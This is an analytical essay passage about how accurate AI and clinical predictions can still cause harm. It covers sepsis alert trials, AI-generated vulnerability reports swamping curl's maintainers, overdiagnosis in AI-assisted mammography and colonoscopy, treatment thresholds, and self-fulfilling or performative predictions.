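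If an alert has a positive predictive value of 15%, making it a hard stop would delay five or six patients unnecessarily for each patient who needed the delay. Forcing a response makes sense only for the few alerts that are nearly always right about the *decision*.

### Sepsis alerts that may have saved lives

The best case for alerts comes from sepsis, where early treatment matters. At two emergency departments in San Diego, a deep-learning system called COMPOSER alerted the nurse, who then decided whether to call a doctor. To reduce false alarms, the system was designed to mark a case as indeterminate and raise no alert when the patient looked unlike those in its training data. Each nurse received an average of 1.65 alerts a month. Nurses closed only about 6% of alerts without a response and chose "Will Notify MD Immediately" for more than half.

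*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) reports that 9.5% of sepsis patients died in hospital after the alert was launched, against an expected 11.4%, which would mean 22 lives saved in five months. Much of that gain depends on a statistical model's prediction that, without the alert, the death rate would have risen from its pre-launch level of 10.3%. Measured against the 10.3%, the gain is about nine lives. Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals, and there was no control group. The study also didn't examine patients who turned out not to have sepsis, so it couldn't measure any care that they lost.

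The SCREEN trial avoids that last problem because it counted deaths among all 60,055 patients on its wards, whether or not they had set off an alert. If a patient died because a nurse was busy with someone else's alert, that death would count against the system. The trial ran in five Saudi hospitals from October 2019 to July 2021. Its alert was crude, firing when a patient had at least two of fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion. But the staff had trained for it, and the hospitals expected them to acknowledge and document each alert, as NEJM Clinician describes. About one patient in seven triggered it, and both nurses and doctors acknowledged it for more than 70% of those patients.

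Every ward began with the alerts hidden. The researchers then switched them on for a few wards at a time, in random order, until every ward had them. The raw death rate was 3.2% with alerts and 3.1% without. After adjustment for ward and date, the risk of death was 15% lower with alerts (relative risk 0.85, 0.77 to 0.93), or about one fewer death per 206 patients, according to a summary by Critical Care Reviews.

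The adjustment is legitimate because alerts came on later in the trial, when more patients were arriving with COVID-19 (11.8% of the alert group, against 5.2% of the others), so the raw comparison is biased against the alerts. Still, the entire benefit depends on getting that adjustment right in the middle of a pandemic. Some outcomes were also worse with alerts, even after adjustment: the odds of an emergency resuscitation call were 24% higher, the odds of starting dialysis or similar treatment were 20% higher, and the odds of a *C. difficile* infection, which often follows antibiotics, were 30% higher.

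Smaller trials are compatible with a benefit of this size but can't confirm it. *The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality* (Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck, 2025) pooled seven randomised trials with 3,409 sepsis patients and found an odds ratio for death of 0.84, with an interval from 0.60 to 1.18. Patients in those trials got antibiotics only about five minutes sooner, which makes a large effect on survival harder to believe. For patients who deteriorate for any reason, Amusa and colleagues list one randomised trial in which deaths fell by 35.6% with a warning system and another in which a digital warning score made no difference.

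SCREEN is a counterexample to the idea that frequent, simple alerts must do harm. However, it tested the alert together with training and an agreed response, so the alert may account for only part of the benefit.

### Too many correct reports

With hospital alerts, it is hard to separate the effect of using up attention from the effect of false alarms. Recent events in open-source software make the two easier to separate. Curl is a free program for transferring data, with billions of installations, and anyone can report a security flaw to its maintainers. During 2025 they received more and more AI-written reports about flaws that didn't exist. The share of valid reports fell from above 15% to below 5%, according to *AI Bug Reports Are Drowning Open Source* (2026), and on 1 February 2026 the maintainers stopped paying rewards for reports.

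Then the reports got better. Daniel Stenberg (2026), curl's maintainer, wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April the nonsense had practically disappeared and the maintainers were confirming 15% to 16% of reports as vulnerabilities, a rate as high as before AI or slightly higher. Willison (2026) quotes a post in which Stenberg said that by May they were getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. In the same post, Stenberg called the pressure unprecedented and mentioned that his wife had begun to worry about his working hours.

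The positive predictive value, then, was about the same as in 2024, but the volume had multiplied. This is close to the comparison that researchers need to study alert fatigue and rarely get. Curl's records show the strain on the maintainers, but they don't show whether the maintainers became worse at recognising serious flaws.

In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, slides from October 2026, Stenberg estimates that each report takes hours to days of work and notes that good ones take longer to assess. An obviously invented flaw is quick to reject. If thirty reports a month took four hours each, they would take 120 hours, three-quarters of a full-time job, and yield about five vulnerabilities.

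Many of the remaining alerts are true but unimportant. Stenberg (2026) reviewed 45 findings from an AI analysis of curl. Of these, 41 identified real problems, but only five of those were vulnerabilities, and the other 36 were ordinary bugs. Three findings weren't bugs, and following the advice in the last one would have introduced the flaw it warned about. Other reports are correct but redundant. In May, Linus Torvalds called the Linux kernel's security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because so many people were using AI to find and report the same flaws.

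In July 2026 the curl maintainers refused all vulnerability reports for a month. They went back to reviewing new features and fixing gaps in the documentation, work that Stenberg (2026) says the reports had crowded out. He called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. He knew of no attack that resulted from it, but said it was too early to tell. In October the project brought a release forward to fix 22 vulnerabilities, after a report of one with a severity rating that only two others had received since 2021. A maintainer who ignores all the reports will sooner or later ignore one that serious, and attackers can use the same tools to find vulnerabilities.

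Curl is fixing more flaws than ever, which presumably makes its users safer, and nobody has measured what they lost through the neglected work, so this can't be called harm in the strict sense. Curl may also be luckier than most projects. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a Linux Foundation survey which found that large projects were still getting the most low-quality AI submissions, and that their maintainers ranked burnout as their top concern. CNCF's *The AI driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026) describes serious flaws mixed in with trivial ones, each of which can take hours or days to evaluate.

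The obvious remedy is for whoever runs the AI to check its findings before reporting them. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft in which staff reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. By Stenberg's account, a flaw is usually quick to fix once someone has confirmed it, so for a project like curl, most of the time saved would come from the checking rather than from supplied fixes.

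## When finding more leads to treating too much

Many of the AI findings about curl were correct but unimportant, and they took up the maintainers' time. In medicine, such a finding can lead to an unnecessary operation, because doctors tend to treat what they find. The argument that accurate advice cannot hurt depends on the assumption that more accurate classification means better outcomes, which can fail when correct findings lead to unnecessary treatment.

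A *false positive* is a flag on someone who doesn't have the condition. For example, a woman whose mammogram looks suspicious goes back for more scans and perhaps a biopsy, which find no cancer. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* defines *overdiagnosis* as finding a cancer that would never have become apparent in the woman's lifetime without screening. She may then have unnecessary surgery and radiotherapy, which is *overtreatment*. According to the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, people often confuse false positives with overdiagnosis, and false positives cause more of the day-to-day burden of screening.

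Further tests usually reveal a false positive, but overdiagnosis usually goes unnoticed because once a surgeon has removed a tumour, nobody can find out what it would have done. The patient and her doctor may well believe that screening saved her life.

Accuracy measures count an overdiagnosed cancer as a correct detection, because researchers usually define a true case by the pathologist's report, and that report confirms cancer. Detecting an overdiagnosed cancer therefore raises an AI's sensitivity and positive predictive value as much as detecting a dangerous one.

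### When treatment is worth the harm

Let p be the probability that a patient needs treatment, meaning that the condition would otherwise harm them and that treating it now would help. Let B be the benefit of treating someone who needs it, after subtracting side effects, and H the harm of treating someone who doesn't. On average, treating such patients gains pB and loses (1 − p)H, so it is worthwhile when

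**p > H / (H + B)**

The right-hand side is the *treatment threshold*, t. If treatment helps those who need it nine times as much as it harms those who don't, t is 10%. If it helps only one and a half times as much as it harms, t is 40%.

A cancer-detection AI estimates the probability that a pathologist would find cancer, not the probability that the patient needs treatment. Suppose it correctly estimates 90% for a group of patients, of whom only 30% need treatment. A doctor who treats patients when their probability of needing treatment is above 40% will treat the whole group if she uses the AI's estimate as that probability. On average, the patients will be worse off than if she had not treated them.

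To judge a test across a whole population, statisticians use *net benefit*:

**net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)**

Here n is the number of people tested, TP the number of true positives and FP the number of false positives. The factor t/(1 − t) equals H/B, the harm of one needless treatment divided by the benefit of one useful treatment. At a threshold of 10%, the harm of nine needless treatments cancels out the benefit of one useful treatment. The formula works only if TP includes only people who needed treatment. Overdiagnosed patients belong in FP because treatment harms them without any benefit.

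### Twelve extra cases

Suppose a screening programme tests 10,000 people, and an AI raises the number of cases found from 50 to 62 with no extra false alarms. Four of the 12 extra cases are dangerous, and the other eight would never have caused harm. If doctors treat all 12, the extra treatment helps overall only if treating one dangerous case early does more than twice as much good as treating one harmless case does harm.

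| Benefit of treating a dangerous case early | Treatment threshold | Change in net benefit per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the harm of treating a harmless case | 40% | −1.3 |
| 2 times | 33% | 0 |
| 4 times | 20% | +2.0 |
| 9 times | 10% | +3.1 |

Someone who counted all 12 as true positives would report a gain of 12 in every row. If a pathologist would confirm the condition in 80 of the 10,000 people, the AI would also have raised sensitivity from 62.5% to 77.5%.

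The overall share of harmless cases can obscure how high that share is among the cases the AI added. If 10 of the original 50 cases were harmless, the overall share rises only from 20% to 29%, even though two-thirds of the added cases were harmless.

This example favors the AI because it assumes that all four dangerous cases benefit from early diagnosis. Some cancers are just as curable once symptoms appear, and others are fatal no matter how early doctors find them. If early treatment helps only two of the four and makes no difference to the other two, the benefit has to be more than four times the harm.

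### The first mammography software

In 1998, long before modern AI, the US Food and Drug Administration approved software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms to help radiologists find breast cancer. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, raised its payments for the software in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. The software cost over $400 million a year, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015).

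Of 43 mammography centres in Colorado, New Hampshire and Washington State, seven adopted the software between 1998 and 2002. Their results changed as follows:

| Per 1,000 screening mammograms | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Recalls for more tests | 101 | 132 |
| Biopsies | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found | 4.15 | 4.20 |
| Invasive cancers | 2.98 | 2.63 |
| In situ cancers | 1.17 | 1.57 |

The seven centres recalled 31 more women per 1,000 and found almost the same number of cancers. Most of the harm came from false positives, so this is a case of inaccurate advice. The software put up to four marks on the average mammogram, and radiologists had to look at nearly 2,000 false marks for every mark on a cancer.

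The last two rows may show overdiagnosis. An in situ cancer hasn't spread beyond the duct or lobule where it began. Many never become invasive, but doctors can't reliably tell which ones will, so they usually treat them. The software was good at marking the specks of calcium that often accompany in situ cancers. After these centres began using it, in situ cancers rose from 28% to 37% of all cancers found. But only 156 women there had cancer in the period with the software, and the change was barely statistically significant.

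Lehman and colleagues had far more data, from 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists read between 2003 and 2009. By then, radiologists no longer raised more false alarms with the software. Specificity was 91.6% with it and 91.4% without it, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. The main difference was again in in situ cancers, of which they found 1.2 per 1,000 women with the software and 0.9 without it. They found invasive cancers at nearly the same rate, 2.9 with the software and 3.0 without it.

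However, 107 radiologists who worked both with and without the software caught 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it, perhaps because they tended to pass over tumours it hadn't marked. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this result because it comes from a subgroup.

Neither dataset can show whether the extra in situ cancers were harmless, because the researchers counted cancers for only about a year after each mammogram. Finding these cancers early might have prevented invasive ones years later. Even so, insurers were paying for software that found more in situ cancers, which are the least likely to kill, without finding more invasive ones.

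### A modern system in Sweden

The best evidence on modern AI comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, which randomised almost 106,000 Swedish women in 2021 and 2022. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, an AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest. The AI also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists were supposed to read the images before turning the marks on.

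Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported what the radiologists found at screening in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. The count of *interval cancers*, those diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next scheduled screening, followed in January 2026. *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (ecancer, 2026) gives the figures.

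| | With AI (53,043 women) | Standard (52,872 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Invasive | 270 | 217 |
| In situ | 68 | 45 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers over two years | 82 | 93 |
| All cancers | 420 | 355 |

These results are far better than the old software's. Radiologists found 29% more cancers with only seven more false positives, and they did 44% fewer readings. They also rejected most of the AI's warnings. They were instructed to recall women with the highest scores, about 1% of the total, unless the finding was obviously false, but they recalled only 39% of these women.

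It is harder to say how many of the extra cancers needed treatment. The AI group had 76 more cancers at screening but only 11 fewer in the next two years, which leaves 65 more in total. Randomisation should have meant that both groups started with about the same number of cancers. Some of the 65 may be due to chance, since a rough 95% interval runs from 10 to 120. The rest must be cancers that would have surfaced after the two years or not at all.

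Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, but a rise in sensitivity can't distinguish between those two explanations. If all 76 extra cancers had been harmless, and the AI group had had 93 interval cancers like the other group, sensitivity would still have risen to 78.4% (338 out of 431) without any woman being better off.

Interval cancers are better evidence, because a drop in their number means that screening caught cancers that would soon have caused symptoms. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that the 12% drop in MASAI was not statistically significant. Aggressive subtypes fell more sharply, from 59 to 43, but with counts this small, that could also be chance.

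Most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The same panel concludes from this that finding them was a real benefit and not overdiagnosis, which doesn't follow because an overdiagnosed invasive cancer would look the same. The tumours' biology is more informative, and the evidence from it is mixed. The AI group had 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with 6 in the standard group, but 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive grade.

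Twelve of the extra in situ cancers were high-grade and likely to become invasive. Hernström and colleagues concede that the nine extra intermediate-grade ones could add to overdiagnosis. ScienceBlog's *AI Catches More Breast Cancers and Cuts Radiologist Workload by Nearly Half* points out that the AI group had no matching drop in in situ cancers found between screenings. (It also wrongly describes some of the extra cancers as low-grade, because each group had three of the lowest grade.) The lack of a drop is weak evidence of overdiagnosis, because in situ cancers seldom cause symptoms and few would turn up between screenings in either group. Any benefit from removing them would appear years later as fewer invasive cancers.

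Following the same women through later screenings could show whether the extra cancers the AI found were dangerous. If they were, the standard group should catch up as those cancers grow, but if they were harmless, the gap should remain. However, many Swedish regions have already started using AI in screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. If women in the standard group get AI at their next appointment, radiologists will find the harmless cancers in that group too, and the gap will close whether or not the extra cancers were dangerous.

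Overdiagnosis estimates from ordinary screening don't help much. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives a published range of about 10% to more than 50%, while Allegretto, in *Breast cancer overdiagnosis rates are low in mammography screening*, reports a British estimate of 3.7% of the cancers found at screening. Even a precise figure would describe the average cancer found at screening, whereas AI adds cancers that radiologists would otherwise have missed. If half of those were harmless, adding AI would still do more good than harm as long as treating a dangerous cancer early helps more than a needless treatment hurts. MASAI gives reason for optimism about that balance but hasn't measured it.

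### Small polyps and three verdicts

In colonoscopy, guideline panels have had to decide whether finding more is worth it. *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance*, a position statement from the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy, draws on 44 randomised trials with more than 30,000 patients:

| Share of patients in whom doctors found | With AI | Without AI |
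|---|---|---|
| At least one adenoma | 44.7% | 36.7% |
| An advanced growth | 12.7% | 11.5% |
| A polyp with no tendency to become cancer | 34.0% | 28.8% |

The extra growths that doctors find with AI are mostly small adenomas, few of which would ever become cancer, and harmless polyps. Doctors remove both kinds, and patients with adenomas often have to return for more colonoscopies.

None of the trials lasted long enough to count cancers prevented, so the panels relied on a simulation of the following ten years. Per 10,000 patients, it predicted 71 bowel cancers with AI and 82 without, 13 deaths instead of 15, and 635 more patients in follow-up, or about 58 for each cancer prevented. It predicted no increase in bleeding or perforation.

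Even the estimate of 11 prevented cancers is doubtful, because the simulation based its link between adenomas and cancer on an observational study of doctors with different detection rates. Doctors who find more adenomas may also be more thorough in other ways, such as removing polyps completely, and an AI that marks small polyps wouldn't make other doctors more thorough in those ways. The simulation also didn't account for the possibility that doctors lose skill as they get used to the AI.

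Three panels reviewed this kind of evidence and reached different conclusions. Foroutan, Vandvik and colleagues (2025), in *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy*, made a weak recommendation against routine use because the burdens were likely and the benefits small and uncertain. The European panel used the same trials and simulation but made a weak recommendation in favour, by 13 votes to 6. The American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation either way in *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy*, citing very low certainty about the effect on cancer. Benjamin Lebwohl, who co-wrote the American guideline, was confident that AI would lead to more polyp removals and colonoscopies but less sure that it would reduce cancer, according to Becker's ASC's *AI shows promise in colonoscopy, but uncertainty remains*.

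All three panels accepted that the AI finds more polyps. The first two disagreed about how to weigh a small chance of avoiding cancer against a larger chance of extra procedures and worry, which is the ratio of B to H in the treatment threshold. A more accurate polyp detector wouldn't have narrowed this disagreement. Neither panel had studies of how patients weigh this benefit against these harms when AI is involved, so both had to guess.

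### High risk and treatable

A prediction can also be correct, and about a condition that really is dangerous, and still pick the wrong people to treat. The benefit of treating a group of patients is the difference between two risks:

**benefit = risk without treatment − risk with treatment**

Most predictive systems estimate only one risk, usually the first. Suppose a hospital can treat 100 patients out of 300, and an AI sorts them perfectly by their risk of dying:

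| Group of 100 | Deaths without treatment | Deaths with treatment | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest risk | 60 | 58 | 2 |
| Middle | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Lowest risk | 5 | 4 | 1 |

A hospital saves two lives if it treats the highest-risk group and 15 if it treats the middle group. If doctors working without the AI would have chosen patients at random, they would have saved six on average, so treating the patients this perfectly accurate ranking puts first saves four fewer lives. Many of the highest-risk patients may be too ill for the treatment to work.

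The kidney-injury alerts in Nanjing, too, picked out patients at real risk whom doctors had no proven way to help.

Learning who benefits from treatment is harder than learning who is at risk, because each patient either gets the treatment or doesn't, so nobody sees both outcomes. Researchers can estimate the benefit for groups of similar patients by assigning treatment at random. Ordinary hospital records are a poor substitute for random assignment, partly because doctors treated many of the patients who looked most at risk, which changed the outcomes the AI learns from.

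The distinction matters outside medicine too. Suppose two defendants each have a 40% chance of missing their court date, one because he forgets appointments and the other because he plans to leave town. A text message the day before might cut the first man's chance to 10% and leave the second's unchanged. A judge who sees only their risk scores may detain both, even though a reminder would probably have been enough to get the first man to court.

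## When a prediction changes the outcome it predicts

A judge who detains a defendant because of a high risk score also prevents him from missing his court date, so nobody finds out whether the score was right. The argument that accurate advice cannot hurt depends on Y, the truth about a case, being fixed. A fracture is there whatever the radiologist decides, but with forecasts of survival or unpaid loans, what people do after reading the forecast affects whether it comes true.

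When people act on a prediction, their actions can make it come true (a *self-fulfilling prediction*) or make it wrong (a *self-defeating prediction*), as when a warning prompts a treatment that prevents the illness.

### Thirty more deaths and a better score

Suppose a hospital treats 200 patients with the same illness, in two groups of 100. With treatment, 80% of the first group and 40% of the second survive. An AI learns from the hospital's records and correctly predicts that patients in the second group are less likely to survive. The treatment is hard on patients, so the hospital reserves it for those with good prospects. Without it, survival in the second group falls to 10%.

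| | Survivors in first group | Survivors in second group | Deaths | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | 80 | 40 | 80 | 0.71 |
| Only first group treated | 80 | 10 | 110 | 0.85 |

The AI's accuracy appears to improve even though thirty more people die. The AUC (*area under the curve*) is the share of survivor–death pairs in which the survivor had the better forecast, with ties counting as half. At first, 120 survivors and 80 deaths make 9,600 pairs. The survivor had the better forecast in 4,800 pairs and the forecasts were tied in 4,000, so the AUC is (4,800 + 2,000) / 9,600 = 0.71. After the change, it is (7,200 + 1,250) / 9,900 = 0.85. The AUC rises because the patients who lost their treatment already had the worse forecast, so the survival gap between the two forecast groups widened.

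This is a simple case of a result that van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues proved in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025). They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors act on it, and harmful if some group of patients then does worse than under the old treatment policy. Their proof assumes that the model sorts patients into two groups and that the mix of patients stays the same. It also assumes that doctors used to treat everyone or no one, and now treat only patients whose predicted chance of the outcome is above a cut-off.

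If the treatment helps both groups and doctors reserve it for the one with better prospects, the AUC always rises. Whether patients gain or lose depends on what doctors did before:

| Before | Now | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated everyone | Treat those with good prospects | Harm | Benefit |
| Treated no one | Treat those with good prospects | Benefit | Harm |
| Treated everyone | Treat those at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
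| Treated no one | Treat those at high risk | Harm | Benefit |

These conditions don't depend on the model's accuracy on past records, so a model that performs excellently on another hospital's records can still cause harm. Yet van Amsterdam and colleagues note that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI focuses on predictive performance.

The proof covers only all-or-nothing treatment policies, which are rare in practice. The authors recommend the table only for reviewing a model that a hospital has already adopted without a proper trial. But in their simulations, harm occurred even with ordinary treatment effects, sometimes while the AUC rose by more than 0.1.

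They also give a more realistic example, in which a cancer centre reserves radiotherapy for the patients likely to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre denies them radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond better to it. Doctors already use survival forecasts this way for small-cell lung cancer. One purpose of the Manchester score is to spare patients with poor prospects a treatment that seems futile. That is good for those patients if the treatment really is futile, but a survival forecast can't establish that.

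### Why steady calibration can be a bad sign

Checking calibration would have exposed the problem in the two-group example, since the AI gave the second group a 40% chance of survival and only 10% survived. But a model that stays calibrated may not have helped anyone. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both on the old records and after doctors start acting on it, in each group either the treatment stayed the same or changing it made no difference to the outcome. The forecasts are based on what happened under the old policy, so if they still match the outcomes, the outcomes haven't changed.

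The authors conclude that such a model is not useful for treatment decisions. This is right for the outcome the model predicts, but too strong in general. If a model led doctors to stop a treatment that did nothing for survival, its survival forecasts would stay calibrated, but patients would benefit by avoiding the side effects. The proof also depends on each forecast applying to only one kind of patient. In a larger model, a forecast of 40% may cover many kinds of patient, and gains for some could cancel out losses for others.

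### A good warning that looks wrong

A forecast that a disease will spread can prompt drastic public health measures, and then seem wrong because the measures worked, as *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) points out. The same can happen on a smaller scale in a clinic.

Suppose an AI correctly estimates that 100 patients have a 40% risk of a heart attack and another 100 have a 10% risk. Doctors had been treating neither group, but now they start treating the high-risk group, and its risk falls to 10%. This prevents 30 heart attacks. But because the two groups now have the same risk, the AI's AUC drops from 0.70 to 0.50, which is no better than chance, and a hospital that judged the AI by its AUC would switch it off.

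Retraining the AI on the new records could also undo the benefit. Those records show a 10% risk in both groups, because they include the effect of the treatment. If doctors treat only patients with a predicted risk above 20%, they stop treating the first group, and its heart attack rate returns to 40%. After the next retraining, the AI predicts a high risk for this group again, doctors resume treatment, and the cycle repeats.

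*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) shows that repeated retraining can cause a swing of this kind when doctors respond strongly to the predictions. When they respond more gradually, the predictions can settle down. Suppose a patient's untreated risk is 40%, and doctors do more when the prediction is higher, lowering the risk by 20 points after a prediction of 40% and by 10 points after a prediction of 20%. The original model predicts 40%, so doctors lower the risk to 20%. The retrained model predicts 20%, so doctors do less and the risk is 30%. Later rounds bring the risk to 25% and then 27.5%, and both the prediction and the risk approach 26.7%.

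At that point the prediction is accurate, because it includes the effect of doctors reading it. But the patient was better off with the original model, because its prediction of 40%, though apparently wrong, led doctors to keep the risk at 20%.

*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2023) estimated how much accuracy models might lose this way, using a simulation based on 130,000 intensive care admissions. With sensitivity fixed at 90%, a model that predicted deaths lost 9% to 39% in specificity after one round of retraining. A new model lost 8% to 15% if the hospital built it while doctors were acting on a different one. The range is wide because the loss depends on how often doctors follow a model and how well their treatments work, which hospitals rarely know in advance.

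Retraining can also make a harmful policy look justified. In the two-group example, a retrained AI would give the second group a 10% chance of survival. It would be perfectly calibrated, with an AUC of 0.85, but those measures wouldn't show that treatment could save 30 of those patients. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar hypothetical case. A hospital refuses ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to anyone with less than a 10% chance of survival. A model gives certain transplant patients a 9% chance, so the hospital refuses them ECMO and they die. The retrained model then gives similar patients a 0% chance.

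Scotland's health service has faced this problem with SPARRA, a score it has used since 2006 to predict emergency hospital admissions. Family doctors can see the score and try to prevent the admission. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) reports that a new version is more accurate. Of the 50,000 people it ranks highest, about 4,000 more went on to need admission than of the 50,000 ranked highest by the old version. But the developers trained the new version on records from years when doctors were already acting on the old score. If doctors had successfully helped people with some risk factor, that factor would look harmless in the records, and the new score could direct help away from the people who needed it.

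They propose showing doctors whichever of the two scores is higher. This sacrifices a little accuracy to avoid underestimating anyone's risk. They describe the danger as potential and haven't measured how much the old score changed the records.

### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) set out the general theory in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

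Let θ stand for a model, and D(θ) for the cases and outcomes that result when people act on that model. The model's *performative risk* is its average loss on D(θ), the data it helped to produce. Perdomo and colleagues then distinguish two kinds of good model:

**Optimal: θ\* has the lowest average loss when each model θ is scored on its own D(θ)**

**Stable: θ\* has the lowest average loss when every model θ is scored on D(θ\*)**

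A stable model is the best fit to the data it has produced, so retraining on those data returns the same model. As *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) puts it, the model's optimality "cannot be refuted" by those data. An optimal model might not be the best fit to the data it has produced, but no other model would have a lower loss once people had acted on that other model's predictions.

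Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, but their formulas also fit a school. Suppose half the students are strong and half are weak, and without any predictions 70% of the strong students and 30% of the weak ones would pass an exam. Teachers give more attention to students whom a model predicts will pass, so a student's chance of passing rises by one percentage point for every four points the prediction is above 50%, and falls by one for every four points it is below.

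| Model | Predicted pass rates (strong, weak) | Actual pass rates (strong, weak) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before teachers saw predictions | 70%, 30% | 75%, 25% | 0.190 |
| Stable | 76.7%, 23.3% | 76.7%, 23.3% | 0.179 |
| Optimal | 90%, 10% | 80%, 20% | 0.170 |

Repeatedly retraining the first model leads to the stable one. The optimal model's predictions are exaggerated, but it has the smallest error because the exaggeration makes the results easier to predict. It is also the worst of the three for weak students, of whom only 20% pass, compared with 30% if teachers had seen no predictions. "Optimal" means only that the model minimizes the chosen loss, which here doesn't measure how well the students do.

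Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining reaches a stable model if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and a small change in the model causes a small enough change in the data. Under similar conditions, stable and optimal models are close together. How close depends on how strongly people respond, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which retraining settles on the model with the highest performative risk. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of learning algorithms reaches a form of stability no matter how people respond, but leaves open when a stable model is also a good one. A hospital therefore can't conclude that its model predicts well or helps patients just because retraining no longer changes it.

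### Withdrawing life support

The clearest real setting for self-fulfilling predictions is coma after cardiac arrest, though the forecasts come from doctors and standard tests, not AI. Most of these patients who die do so after doctors withdraw life support because they expect a poor recovery. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* describes such a patient and accepts that withdrawal can be a highly reasonable decision. But if the forecast was wrong, nobody will find out, because the patient's death is recorded as confirming it.

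In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) estimated how often this happens by asking 38 experts to review 1,431 deaths at one American centre. Most of these patients had died after doctors withdrew life support because of a poor neurological forecast, and the rest had died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest. For each patient, three or four experts independently estimated the chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued.

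In 63.8% of cases, at least one expert put the chance of recovery at 1% or more, and in 15.9% all of them did. But 1% is a low threshold. At least one expert put the chance at 10% or more in 14% of cases, and all of them did in only 18 cases, about 1%. The estimates are also opinions about an outcome nobody can observe, and the experts knew that the patients had died. The study makes it likely that some patients died who would have recovered, but it can't give a reliable number.

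Better evidence comes from patients whose doctors kept treating them. Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, followed 101 patients at eight German hospitals who were still in a coma after three days and whose life support continued for at least four weeks. A year later, 33 had recovered well enough to count as good outcomes. Relying on a single warning sign would have wrongly predicted a poor outcome for some of these 33. In the first week, 5 of the 29 tested had lacked normal pupil and corneal reflexes, and 2 of 19 had shown the worst type of brain-wave pattern. But no patient with two or more bad signs within 14 days had a good outcome.

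So a doctor who withdrew life support after one bad sign could have caused the death that the sign seemed to predict. Waiting for a second bad sign would have prevented that mistake in this group. But the group is small. Even if all 33 patients with good outcomes had had enough tests, finding no errors among them could not rule out a true error rate of up to about 9%. The study also excluded patients whose doctors withdrew life support early, and the doctors knew the test results. *Prognostic value of ‘late’ electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* is similarly reassuring about careful forecasts, because some of its patients stayed on life support despite poor findings and none of them made an unexpected late recovery.

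Together, these studies suggest that self-fulfilling forecasts are a real danger when doctors act early or on a single test, and a smaller one when they wait and combine several tests. An AI trained on ordinary hospital records would learn from both kinds of decision, and the records would not distinguish patients who could not have recovered from those who might have recovered if doctors had not acted on the forecast.

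### Predicting the outcome of each treatment

In the two-group example, the AI's figure of 40% was the chance of survival *with* treatment, and the hospital used it to decide who should go without. What it needed was a forecast for each option. Suppose 75% of the first group would survive untreated:

| | Survival with treatment | Survival without treatment | Lives saved per 100 treated |
|---|---|---|---|
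| First group | 80% | 75% | 5 |
| Second group | 40% | 10% | 30 |

A hospital that could treat only 100 patients would now choose the second group. Researchers call forecasting outcomes under a stated treatment *prediction under intervention*. It also makes retraining safer, because changing who gets a treatment doesn't necessarily change how it affects a given kind of patient.

The necessary data are hard to get. The hospital in the example had treated everyone, so its records held no information about survival without treatment, and no algorithm could have estimated the 10% from them. The best source is a large randomised trial that recorded patients' characteristics in detail.

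Ordinary records can be used to estimate a treatment's effect if similar patients received different treatments and the records include every factor that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) warns that this fails when decisions depended on something unrecorded, such as the decision-maker's own assessment of the case. If doctors gave a drug mainly to patients who looked robust but didn't record that judgment, the drug will seem to work better than it does.

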